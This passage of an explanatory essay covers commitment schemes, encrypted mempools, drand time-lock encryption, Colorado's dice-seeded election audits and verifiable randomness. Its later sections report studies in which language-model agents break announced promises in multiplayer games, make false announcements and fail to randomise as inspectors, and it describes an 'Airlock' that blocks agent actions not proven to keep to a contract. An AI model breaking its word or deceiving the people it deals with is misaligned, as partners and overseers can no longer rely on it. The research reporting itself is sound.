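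zkSecurity's *Aptos Encrypted Mempool*, an audit that began in March 2026, explains an attack that the scheme had to rule out. Suppose the next block has the tags 2 and 5, so f₂(X) = (X − 2)(X − 5) and f₂(4) = −2. Signatures of this type combine in the same proportions as the polynomials, provided the proportions add up to 1. An attacker could therefore take the two public signatures and compute a valid one for 2f₂ − f₁. At 4 this polynomial equals −4 + 4, or zero, so the attacker could read the transaction that no block had included. The scheme prevents this by multiplying each block's polynomial by a different secret random number, so the attacker can't tell which proportions would give zero.

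Aptos validators release their results only after the block is final. If decryption then fails, for example because the key is unavailable, the transaction normally fails permanently and the sender still pays. In *TrX*, Fernando, Policharla and colleagues (2025) found that encryption in their implementation added 27 milliseconds, or 14 percent, to the time between a block's proposal and its execution, which implies a total of about 220 milliseconds. Most of these researchers work for Aptos Labs, which develops the blockchain.

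Encryption hides a transaction's action and its details, but according to Aptos' *Encrypted Pending Transactions*, observers may still see the sender, fee settings, expiry time, signatures and sometimes the name of the function it calls. SKALE, another blockchain network, hides the recipient and data until the transaction is final, according to its *Encrypted Transactions*.

Aptos measures computing work in units of gas, which users pay for. For an encrypted transaction, it doubles the minimum price of a unit from 100 to 200 octas (an octa is a hundred-millionth of an APT, the network's currency) and adds 375 units for the decryption. At these minimum prices, a simple transfer that uses 150 units costs 15,000 octas unencrypted and (150 + 375) · 200 = 105,000 octas encrypted, seven times as much. For a transaction that uses 3,000 units, the cost rises from 300,000 to 675,000 octas, 2.25 times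 as much.

An agent can also give away the contents of an encrypted transaction by testing it first. Software often runs these tests on a public server, and Aptos doesn't encrypt them. An observer who sees a test and then an encrypted transaction from the same account can guess that they match, so Aptos' *Encrypted Mempool* strongly discourages testing this way.

### When a key provider withholds the key

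Ethereum has no encrypted mempool built into its protocol. *EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) proposes one that leaves the choice of encryption open. Anyone could register as a key provider, whether a committee, an operator of secure hardware or a service based on delay puzzles. Each transaction would have a readable envelope that pays the fee and an encrypted payload containing the action. Encrypted transactions would go at the end of a block, and their payloads would run at the start of the next block.

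Once a block is public, each provider has to publish either the key or a notice that it is withholding the key for every transaction that uses one of its keys. A group of validators records which valid keys arrived in time. If a key is missing, the blockchain continues without running the payload, but the sender still pays for the full amount of gas named in the envelope.

Luhn permits withholding so that others cannot force the early decryption of a waiting transaction. Suppose Alice's waiting transaction uses key 17. A bot could send its own transaction that also names key 17 and get it into an earlier block. A provider that always released the key would then expose Alice's order. A provider that releases only keys whose names begin with the sender's address can refuse the bot.

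But permission to withhold again allows selective abort, now by the key provider. One commenter on *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP* objected that the key provider for an order to buy ether at the end of a block could watch the market and release the key only if the trade had become profitable. This option costs the envelope fee. Withholding also changes the conditions for later payloads. Luhn counts this as one bit of influence per key, so a provider with five keys could choose among up to 32 outcomes, much as a validator with the last five slots can in RANDAO. Senders must therefore trust every provider whose transactions come before theirs in the block. The draft contains no penalty for unjustified withholding, though providers may voluntarily agree to one.

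| | Shutter on Gnosis Chain | Aptos | EIP-8105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Live since July 2024 | Live | Draft |
| Who decrypts | Keypers, seven at first | Validators, weighted by stake | Any registered provider |
| When the key appears | After a contract fixes the order | After the block is final | After the block is public, but before it is final |

The timing in the last column leaves a gap. If the network abandons a published block, a transaction may become public without having run.

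Luhn's team no longer asks for its design to be included in Hegotá, a planned Ethereum upgrade. In *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the team supports a rival design, LUCID, and keeps its own draft open for comment. The LUCID draft on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site also fixes the order of transactions before any are revealed. It allows "trustless self-decryption", apparently meaning that senders could release their own keys. Senders would then not need a committee, but they could again refuse to reveal their transactions.

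Hiding orders also has a cost for honest traders. Some services auction the right to trade immediately after a user's order and give the user part of the proceeds. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), who works at Flashbots, which builds such services, argues in *SoK* that all current proposals suppress these auctions within the same block, along with the sandwich attacks. His claim may be too broad, since Lührs and colleagues say their plan for Ethereum would still let others trade after a decrypted order.

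### Encrypting to a future round of drand

For a sealed bid with a fixed deadline, the committee doesn't need to see the bid. Drand, a network run by a group of companies, universities and other organisations, publishes random values on a schedule, every three seconds in the version most time-lock software uses. Each value is the members' joint signature on the round number, which anyone can check against the network's public key. Nobody can predict the signature in advance, so a sender can encrypt a message that only a future round's signature will decrypt.

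The method relies on a pairing, an operation that combines two group elements and multiplies their exponents. Pairing g^a with g^b gives E^(ab), where E is the result of pairing g with itself. Suppose we again take exponents modulo 11 and drand's secret key is 8, so its public key is g^8. Suppose also that hashing the round number gives g^3, although in practice nobody would know that the exponent is 3.

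- The sender picks a random 4 and publishes g^4. It pairs g^3 with g^8 and raises the result to the fourth power, which gives E^96, or E^8. It uses this value to encrypt the message.
- When the round arrives, drand signs the round number by raising g^3 to its secret key, which gives g^24, or g^2.
- Anyone can now pair g^2 with g^4, get the same E^8 and read the message.

Before the round, an outsider has only g^3, g^8 and g^4, and in a large group nobody knows a feasible way to compute the result from them.

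Drand signs each round number regardless of how many messages depend on it. Its members cannot withhold a signature for one bidder and release it for the rest, as a key provider under EIP-8105 could. This also means that nobody can postpone an opening. zkSecurity considers a similar design in which users encrypt transactions to a block number, but rejects it because a transaction that missed its block would still become readable. Drand therefore suits auctions and forecasts with a fixed closing time better than it suits a crowded mempool.

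### Copied ratings on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services, uses drand to stop validators from copying each other's scores. Each of its many subnets has its own task, such as generating text or predicting prices. Miners do the task, and validators test their work and submit scores. The chain combines these scores into a consensus that determines what each miner earns. Validators with more stake have more influence on the consensus, and those whose scores agree with it earn more.

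While the scores were public, this rule rewarded copying. Suppose three validators with equal stakes test a miner and score it 0.50, 0.60 and 0.64. A fourth can skip the testing, read the scores and submit the middle value, 0.60. The fourth validator then matches the consensus better than two of the three that tested the miner, and it has no testing costs.

Bittensor first responded with ordinary commit-reveal. A validator submitted a hash of its scores, its address, the subnet number and a nonce, and revealed the scores later. Including the address stopped copiers from replaying the hash, but each validator still had to send its own reveal. In 2025 Bittensor moved to time-lock encryption. The validator now encrypts its scores to a future drand round, and the chain decrypts them after drand publishes that round's signature, even if the validator has gone offline or changed its mind. At first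 the encrypted data contained only the scores, so a copier could submit another validator's ciphertext as its own. Developers later added the validator's identity to the encrypted data, which lets the chain reject such copies.

A copier can still use old scores once they are revealed. Its rating will be badly wrong if a miner's score has since fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, but it loses almost nothing if the score has only slipped to 0.59, so sealing the scores helps only in subnets where the ranking of miners keeps changing. A subnet's owner can lengthen the delay, but new miners are protected from removal for only a limited period. If the scores stay sealed for longer than that, a good newcomer may be removed before its ratings count. Encryption also doesn't stop validators from sharing their scores privately.

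### Seven can read early, four can block

Every committee can fail by decrypting transactions too early or by not decrypting them at all. In a committee of 10 with a threshold of 7, any seven members can secretly decrypt everything early. Any four can block the opening by staying away, because only six remain. Raising the threshold makes early decryption harder but blocking easier. The table also gives the chance of each failure if each member independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of being absent.

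| Threshold | Members who can read early | Chance | Members who can block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 78 | 7 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 in 6,800 | 5 | 1 in 610 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 in 110,000 | 4 | 1 in 78 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 2 in 3 |

In practice, committee members are rarely independent. If one company runs seven of the ten computers, or somebody bribes their operators, the figures for early reading are of little use. Everyone can see a missed opening, but members who combine their shares in private may leave no sign except a trader's suspiciously good results.

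Lührs and colleagues list possible remedies. Secure hardware could keep a member's share locked until the protocol needs it. "Secret sharing with snitching" is meant to expose members who collude so that others can punish them. Validators on the committee could also forfeit their deposits if they decrypt early. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, concludes that a varied membership, regular rotation and deposits reduce the risk of a captured committee but don't remove it. It recommends spare capacity and a fallback after a timeout in case a committee goes offline.

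Computation has the opposite strengths.

| | Time-lock puzzle | Committee of 10, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read early | Anyone with much faster hardware | Any seven members |
| Who can block the opening | Nobody, if someone does the computation | Any four members |
| Timing | Varies with the solver's hardware and starting date | As punctual as the members |
| Cost of opening | One long computation per message | A short message from each member, for a whole batch |

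Lührs and colleagues reject timed cryptography for Ethereum's mempool because it wastes computation and its timing is uncertain. A trader whose order should run within seconds can't wait an hour for a puzzle to be solved, but an hour of computing may be reasonable for a single high-value bid if it means not having to trust ten organisations.

A sender could also use both methods. If either one is enough to open the message, four absent members can only delay the opening until somebody solves the puzzle, but seven colluding members or anyone with a very fast chip can read the message early. If opening requires both, reading the message early takes both seven colluding members and a very fast chip, but any four members can again keep it sealed permanently.

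## Election audits by dice roll: proving that a choice was random

A commitment can show that a bidder did not change a bid, but some promises are to choose something at random. An auditor may promise to check a fair sample, or an inspector to visit one day in ten, and others then need to know that nobody picked the sample or the day on purpose. Colorado solves this problem after every statewide election by rolling dice in public.

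Since 2017 Colorado has run risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the voting system's record of them. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) caps this limit at 5 percent for statewide contests in counties whose systems record each ballot card separately.

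A rough calculation shows how many cards an audit must check. Suppose the reported winner leads by 2 percent of the cards. One false record can move a vote from the real winner to the other candidate, which changes the margin by two votes, so if the result is wrong, at least 1 percent of the records must be false. A random sample of 300 cards misses all of them with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. Colorado's formula is more elaborate, but it also requires more cards when the margin is smaller.

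### Files on day 10, dice on day 13

The rule, as the state adopted it in September 2024, sets out these steps:

1. Each county keeps a ballot manifest, a list that shows how many cards are in each batch and which container holds the batch. The county makes this list independently of the voting system.
2. On the tenth day after the election, the county finishes its count and exports a file showing how the system read every card. It checks that this file has as many records as the manifest has cards, and that the vote totals match the results.
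3. By 2 p.m. that day, it uploads both files and their hashes to the state.
4. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting. At least 20 rolls make up the seed, one digit per roll.
5. The state enters the seed into a random number generator based on SHA-256 and publishes the list of selected cards before midnight.
6. In each county, two audit board members from different parties retrieve the cards, or watch staff do so. The board then reports the votes on them, and the state compares its report with the uploaded records. If the risk limit has not been met, the state draws more cards, if necessary until the county has counted every ballot by hand.

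Colorado counties counted ballots until 14 November 2025, and the state held its dice meeting on 17 November (Colorado Department of State, 2025).

A generator of this kind hashes the seed with 1, then with 2, and so on, and converts each hash into a card number. If the first batch holds cards 1 to 50 and the second holds 51 to 100, card 73 is the 23rd card in the second batch. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the selection.

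If the dice came before the upload, a dishonest official could work out which 300 cards the board would examine and falsify only the other records. Fixing the records first prevents this, because the official would have to guess one of 10^20 possible seeds. The seed must also be beyond anyone's control. In the example above, about one seed in 20 gives a sample that misses every false record, so an official who could pick the seed would need about 20 tries. Even someone who controlled only the last roll would have ten seeds to choose from, which would raise the chance of escape from 5 to about 40 percent. (The last proposers in an Ethereum epoch have a similar advantage.)

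The hashes bind the counties to their files but don't hide the files from the state, which receives both. Rule 25 doesn't require the state to publish the hashes before the roll, and unless it does, outsiders have to trust it not to accept a replacement file afterwards. The hashes also can't prevent somebody from replacing a selected paper ballot after the roll to match a false record, so the counties keep the ballots in sealed containers, and the board checks the seals against a log.

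### What one inspection cannot show

Colorado can announce its sample immediately because the records are already fixed, but an inspector who visits repeatedly must keep the next date secret.

Suppose Bob delivers food to Alice's restaurants every day. If he substitutes cheaper ingredients, he gains 10 when Alice doesn't inspect the delivery and loses 90 when she does. If she inspects with probability p, cheating earns him 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p on average. At p = 10 percent he gains nothing, and at 11 percent he loses 1. But if he believes the rate is only 5 percent, he expects to gain 5 and will cheat, whatever the true rate.

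Alice's plan to inspect 10 percent of the time is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Bob can't check it by watching her. If she doesn't inspect today, her rate could be 10 percent, 50 percent or zero. At the promised rate, a month would pass without inspections about 4 percent of the time, and 100 days would include five or fewer inspections about 6 percent of the time, so neither result would prove that she had broken her promise. Her inspections also have to be unpredictable. If she inspects every tenth day, her rate is exactly 10 percent, but Bob can cheat safely on the other nine days.

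*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) leaves open how players in a repeated game can tell whether an opponent used its assigned probabilities or other probabilities over the same actions. It suggests cryptographic protocols such as Blum's as a possible answer.

### The best rate to promise

The rate Alice should promise also depends on her costs. Suppose an inspection costs her 2 and undetected cheating costs her 30. If she catches Bob, he replaces the goods and she pays only for the inspection.

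| Alice's cost | Bob is honest | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice inspects | 2 | 2 |
| Alice does not inspect | 0 | 30 |

In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the best mixed strategy to commit to in a two-player game. For each of the other player's actions, their method finds the probabilities that are best for the committing player while still making that action the other player's best reply. It then picks the best of these results. To keep Bob honest, Alice must inspect at least 10 percent of the time. Inspecting at exactly that rate costs her 0.2 per day, compared with 2 for inspecting every day. If she instead accepts that he will cheat, her rate can be at most 10 percent and her cost is at least 27.2. She should therefore promise 10 percent, or 11 percent at a cost of 0.22 if she doesn't want to rely on Bob being honest when he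 has nothing to gain either way.

If Alice can't commit, she does much worse. If Bob were always honest, she would save money by never inspecting, and he would then start to cheat. In the only equilibrium, she inspects 10 percent of the time and he cheats one day in 15, which costs her an average of 2 per day. This is ten times what she pays with the best commitment, even though she inspects just as often, because Bob has no reason to think she is bound to that rate.

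Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that the computation becomes hard in general with three or more players, or when the committing player is unsure of the other's payoffs.

Voters who test voting machines face a similar problem. In the Benaloh challenge, a voter can make the machine open an encrypted ballot instead of casting it, which reveals whether the machine changed the vote. In an example from *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* (2023), the voter should cast the first ballot with probability 0.8, and test the first and cast the second with probability 0.16.

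In Schelling's payoff table from the first section, Row could benefit from being bound only if it showed Column its action. With a mixed strategy, Alice can show Bob the probability of each action while hiding which one she takes.

### Sealing a seed before the public value

Alice can prove the rate for a single day with two numbers from 0 to 99. She picks the first at random and sends Bob a commitment to it. Later, a public source that neither of them controls produces the second. She adds the two, keeps the last two digits, and inspects if the result is below 10. If she sealed 37 and the public number is 68, the sum is 105 and the last two digits are 05, so she inspects. Whichever number she sealed, exactly ten of the 100 public numbers lead to an inspection. Bob sees the 68 but not the 37, so he still puts the chance of an inspection at 10 percent.

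A hash extends this to a whole month:

1. Alice picks a random 256-bit seed s and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. After he has received it, a public random value R appears, for example from a dice roll or drand.
3. Each day, Alice hashes s, R and the date together, divides the result by 100, and inspects if the remainder is below 10.
4. At the end of the month, she opens s. Bob checks it against the commitment, recalculates all 30 results and compares them with the days on which she came.

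The dates must depend on both R and s. Bob could calculate them too if they depended only on R, and Alice could choose a convenient seed if they depended only on s. About one seed in 24 gives a month with no inspections, so she could find one almost immediately.

Parties without dice or a beacon (a public source of random values) can generate R themselves. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), each participant in a draw commits to a number, but the last one to reveal their number can still quit if they dislike the result.

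A seller who charges a random payment can keep the rule behind it secret. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how the seller can still convince the buyer that the payment was drawn faithfully from a rule the seller had committed to. Secrecy would not help Alice, since her inspections deter Bob only if he knows how often she inspects.

### One key for every day

Opening s reveals the whole month's schedule, so Alice can't prove anything about day 7 until day 30 has passed. A verifiable random function removes this limitation. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan defined it in *Verifiable random functions* (1999) as a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder can prove that the value for one input is correct, while the values for other inputs stay unpredictable.

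The toy group from the first section (arithmetic modulo 23) illustrates a common construction. Alice's secret key is 8, and she publishes 2^8, which is 3. Suppose that hashing "day 7" also gives 8. She raises this hash to her secret key to get her value for the day, 8^8, which is 4. A further hash turns this value into the number that decides whether she inspects. She then proves that the same exponent turns 2 into 3 and 8 into 4, which lets Bob check the 4 without learning her key. Boneh and Naor use the same kind of proof for the checkpoints in a timed commitment.

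The public key therefore works as a commitment to a value for every future day. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find proofs of two different values for the same public key and input. The IETF (2022), which publishes internet specifications, calls this property "uniqueness". An ordinary signature on the date might not be enough, because many signature schemes let a signer produce several valid signatures on one message, so Alice could keep signing until she got a value she liked.

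She could also generate many keys and keep one that gives her a quiet month. To prevent this, each day's input should include a public value that appears after she has registered her key. Even then, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues point out that the 1999 definition does not guarantee fairness when someone generates a key maliciously. This matters to blockchains that use these functions to choose leaders. In 2024, Emanuele Giunta and Alistair Stewart proposed a stronger definition, the unbiasable verifiable random function, to fix this.

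### Retrying, withholding and choosing late

Each method proves little if someone can repeat the draw, hide its result or choose an input after seeing the random value.

| | Dice after an upload | Sealed seed and public value | Verifiable random function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Officials roll again until the sample misses the false records | Alice seals many seeds and opens the most convenient one | Alice registers many keys and uses the most convenient one |
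| Withholding | A county fails to produce a selected ballot | Alice refuses to open the seed | Alice refuses to prove one day's value |
| Choosing late | A county replaces its files after the roll | Alice seals her seed after seeing the public value | Alice picks her key after seeing the public value |

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses all three problems with a protocol called NoCherry. One of its uses is auditing private tests of AI models. The owners of these tests can't publish the questions, because developers might train models on them, but outsiders want to know whether the questions are good.

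The owner commits to every question, includes the current drand round in the list, and registers the list with several independent servers. The value that drand publishes two rounds later determines which questions the owner must reveal. The owner therefore has only a few seconds to get the list to the servers, and an honest server rejects a list that arrives too late.

Without further rules, the owner could easily retry, because reordering the questions produces a new list and a new sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and the audit reveals 100. The owner has a 35 percent chance of escaping detection in one attempt, but an 88 percent chance if it can try five times and show only the best result. With 50 bad questions, five attempts raise the chance only from 0.45 percent to 2.2 percent.

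NoCherry requires the owner and the auditor to agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor also asks the servers directly which list they registered. Otherwise, the owner could see a bad sample, claim that a server had failed and start again under another name. If the owner doesn't reveal a selected question, it counts as a failure. These rules work as long as at least one of the required servers is honest, but a real fault at one server can cause an honest owner to fail the audit.

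Alice's promise needs similar rules. She should register one seed or key per period, and someone else should record when she registers it. An unopened seed should count as a broken promise. If she uses a verifiable random function, she must also prove the values for days on which she did not inspect. Otherwise, she could skip a required inspection and say nothing.

Neither method shows that the list was complete. The test's owner can leave out its worst questions, just as a county could leave out a box of ballots. Colorado partly guards against this by comparing the voting system's file with a separate manifest.

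### Language models asked to choose at random

If Alice's inspector is a language model, telling it to inspect 10 percent of the time doesn't work. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" almost every time when the probability was 49 percent, and the share of "1" answers jumped to near 100 percent as the probability passed one half.

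Newer models behave the same way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster 2026) tested six models with nine stated probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. When they reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely option unless both were equally likely, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. A model like these, acting as an inspector with a stated rate of 10 percent, would almost never inspect. Foster then let the models request random numbers. The table gives the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies, in percentage points, and the gap that perfect random draws would produce in a sample of the same size.

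| | Without random numbers | With random numbers | Perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Gemma 4 still failed to choose randomly when it was shown its earlier choices. Asked to choose an option with probability 1/3, it chose that option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions, while random draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. If Bob had already seen three inspections in such a sequence, he could cheat safely for the rest of it.

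An opponent can exploit these habits. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models were told to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the probabilities should succeed 75 percent of the time, because each server has a one-in-four chance of being inspected. But Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70 percent of 1,024 runs and server D in 0.1 percent, so an attack on D would have succeeded 99.9 percent of the time.

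The problem extends beyond choices between a few options. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution.

Gu and colleagues found that sufficiently large models can reliably turn a given random number into a choice with simple stated probabilities. The number still has to come from a sound source. When the researchers let Gemini models write and run code, the code usually set no seed and the system returned the same "random" result on every run. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead has the model write a random string before it chooses. Even if this brings the choices closer to the stated probabilities, it proves nothing to Bob, because Alice could rerun the model until she got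 a string that suited her. A sealed seed combined with a public value gives the model a number that Bob can check later.

The model must also use the random number. In a second experiment, Foster gave the models an optional random number tool and had them play a game in which a player should choose between two options with equal probability, even if the prize for one of them rises. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were equal. When one prize was larger, it used the tool in only 7 percent of decisions and mostly chose the option with the larger prize. Opponents who had studied a sample of the models' choices could earn 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. The gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

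### A proven draw and a missed inspection

In Foster's experiments, the model's final answer counted as its decision, whatever number it had drawn. A cryptographic proof of the draw would have been valid even if the model had ignored the result. An ordinary program could compute the draw and order the inspection without the model, but someone would still have to carry out the inspection.

Colorado's dice rolls likewise establish which ballots the audit board should examine, but they don't prove that the board examined them properly. For that, the state relies on board members from different parties and a signed report with images of any ballots that do not match.

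Bob also has to wait for the proof, because Alice doesn't open the seed until the end of the month. When he decides whether to cheat on day 7, he has to predict whether she will follow the draw, and she saves 2 every time she skips an inspection. She could put down a deposit and forfeit more than 2 for each inspection she misses. But whoever holds the deposit would have to know whether she came, and Bob could deny that she did.

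## A travel contract for an AI agent: binding what the agent does

An agent can seal the words "I will cooperate", open them correctly, and then defect. Suppose Alice's agent and Bob's agent each agree to do one job for the other. Each job lowers the payoff of the agent that does it by 2 and raises the other side's by 5. They will deal with each other only once, and each must decide whether to do its job before learning what the other did.

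| | Bob's agent works | Bob's agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent works | 3 each | Alice −2, Bob 5 |
| Alice's agent does nothing | Alice 5, Bob −2 | 0 each |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saves 2 by doing nothing, whatever the other does, but if both do nothing they get 0 instead of 3.

Now suppose both agents first exchange sealed messages saying "I will work", and both openings match the commitments. The messages don't change the payoffs in the table, and each agent can still work or do nothing. If Bob's agent works, Alice's agent gets 5 by doing nothing and 3 by working. If Bob's agent does nothing, Alice's agent gets 0 by doing nothing and −2 by working. The same is true after any other pair of messages, so neither agent works in any equilibrium.

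Messages can help in games where an agent loses nothing by keeping a promise. If two agents only need to choose the same file format, an agent that has announced its choice has no reason to change it. In the dilemma, however, an agent loses 2 by keeping its promise.

### When the message is the act

Binding a message does bind the act if the sender has nothing left to do. In rock-paper-scissors, the sealed word "rock" is the move. In the ENS auctions, the contract charged the winner according to the opened bids. Bob can cash a payment Alice signed in advance, and once she releases a decryption key, she can't take it back. In each case, a program or another person acts on the message. However, Alice may still be able to refuse to open her commitment, or empty her account before Bob cashes the payment.

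To solve the dilemma, the instruction also has to depend on what the other agent submits. If a program did an agent's job whenever the agent opened a message saying "work", each agent would seal "do nothing", because that still saves it 2. If both agents instead give the program the instruction "work if the other agent gave this same instruction, and otherwise do nothing", each gets 3. An agent that submits anything else gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed instructions of this kind in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium".

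### Evidence for someone who can punish

If Bob holds a signature on "I will work by Friday", he can show it to a third party, and Alice can't claim that her agent promised something else. Sealing the promise first keeps it hidden from competitors until there is a dispute. Bob still needs separate evidence that the agent did not do the work.

The value of this evidence depends on the punishment. Suppose a court or marketplace would impose a loss of 5 on Alice if Bob convinced it that her agent broke a promise. Without a signature, Bob succeeds one time in four, so Alice's expected loss is 1.25, which is less than the 2 her agent saves by doing nothing. If the signature raises his chance of success to one in two, her expected loss is 2.5, and her agent does better by working.

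The punishment also has to fall on someone. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, note that the law does not generally treat an agent as a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. The paper studies contracts that language-model agents negotiate for themselves, ranging from plain language to code.

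### Broken promises in six games

Language models often break promises when nobody can punish them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models the rules of six games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

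Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, a volunteer gets nothing, and the other players get a dollar each as long as somebody volunteers. If two of three players have promised to volunteer, one of them can back out and gain a dollar at no cost to the others. In another game, players put up to five tokens each into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. If three players all keep a promise to put in five, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them breaks it and puts in nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

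On average, the models took opportunities to gain 72.9 percent of the time when doing so didn't hurt the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when it did.

The researchers chose the promises and told each model, in the rules, to maximise its payout. A model may not regard an announcement it never made as a promise, and the models' explanations fit this reading. A judge model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, most of that reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

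In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same types of games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements, and then acted. Between rounds, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted them.

The results varied more between games than between models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game that rewards matching effort, but broke 61.9 percent of them in the volunteering game. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. (The paper says that a single model ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent, but those two figures belong to Claude and Llama.)

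One of the games closely resembles the dilemma between Alice's and Bob's agents. Five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5 to the person eating it, while an expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each.

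Agents that break most of their promises in this game aren't always playing selfishly. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 percent of their promises and ordered the expensive dish every round, gaining 2. Llama agents broke 98.4 percent but gained 2.99, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

Honest announcements do not guarantee cooperation either. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. But they ordered the expensive dish every time and still gained 2.

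A Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to believe their announcements and order the cheap dish. It gained 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents.

In the groups that broke the most promises, the private plans had already described the deviation more than 90 percent of the time. These plans are text the models generated, so they may not show how the models decided. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

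A promise can also fail because the agent has no means of keeping it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises in conversation. For example, an assistant without a timer or a calendar might promise to remind the user tomorrow. A promise is credible only if the agent will be both able and motivated to keep it, and a seal affects neither ability nor motivation.

### Are agents less bound by promises than people?

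The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that combining AI agents with decentralization and cryptocurrency could create autonomous agents that nobody can stop. Such an agent could break a promise without risk of punishment. This does not mean that agents in general are less bound by promises than people. The experiments above do not test that, because both used only language models and so provide no human rate to compare with the 56.6 percent. People told to maximise their winnings would probably break some promises too. A fair test would give people and models the same games, stakes and instructions.

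*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and claims that nobody can shame an agent, or imprison or fine it "in any meaningful way". This is fair for an anonymous program with no assets, but too strong for an agent that has put down a deposit or whose owner a court can find.

A clearer difference from people is that agents lack a stable identity. Reputation might make up for this if an agent's record follows it from one partner to the next. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, includes a setting in which agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' past behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that, in this benchmark, cooperation based on repeated play weakens when partners change. The benchmark does not measure whether agents keep their word, though.

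### The family, the agency and the Airlock

Ciliberto and colleagues take a different approach. They don't try to make the agent want to keep its promise, but block any action that it can't prove is within the contract. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has these terms:

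- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency earns 300 euros, held in escrow, when all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa.
- The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

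A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the escrow. The agent runs inside it and can act only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book one, download mail, send the passport and claim the payment. Before signing, both sides check which software the Airlock is running.

Each time the agent calls a tool, it must supply a proof, written in a formal language, that the call keeps to the contract. The Airlock decides what the agent has to prove. Each tool has a model that describes all the states that could arise while the tool runs. A state is a set of records, such as the money committed so far and the people who have received the passport. The agent must prove that, starting from any permitted state that fits what it can see, every state the model allows satisfies the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

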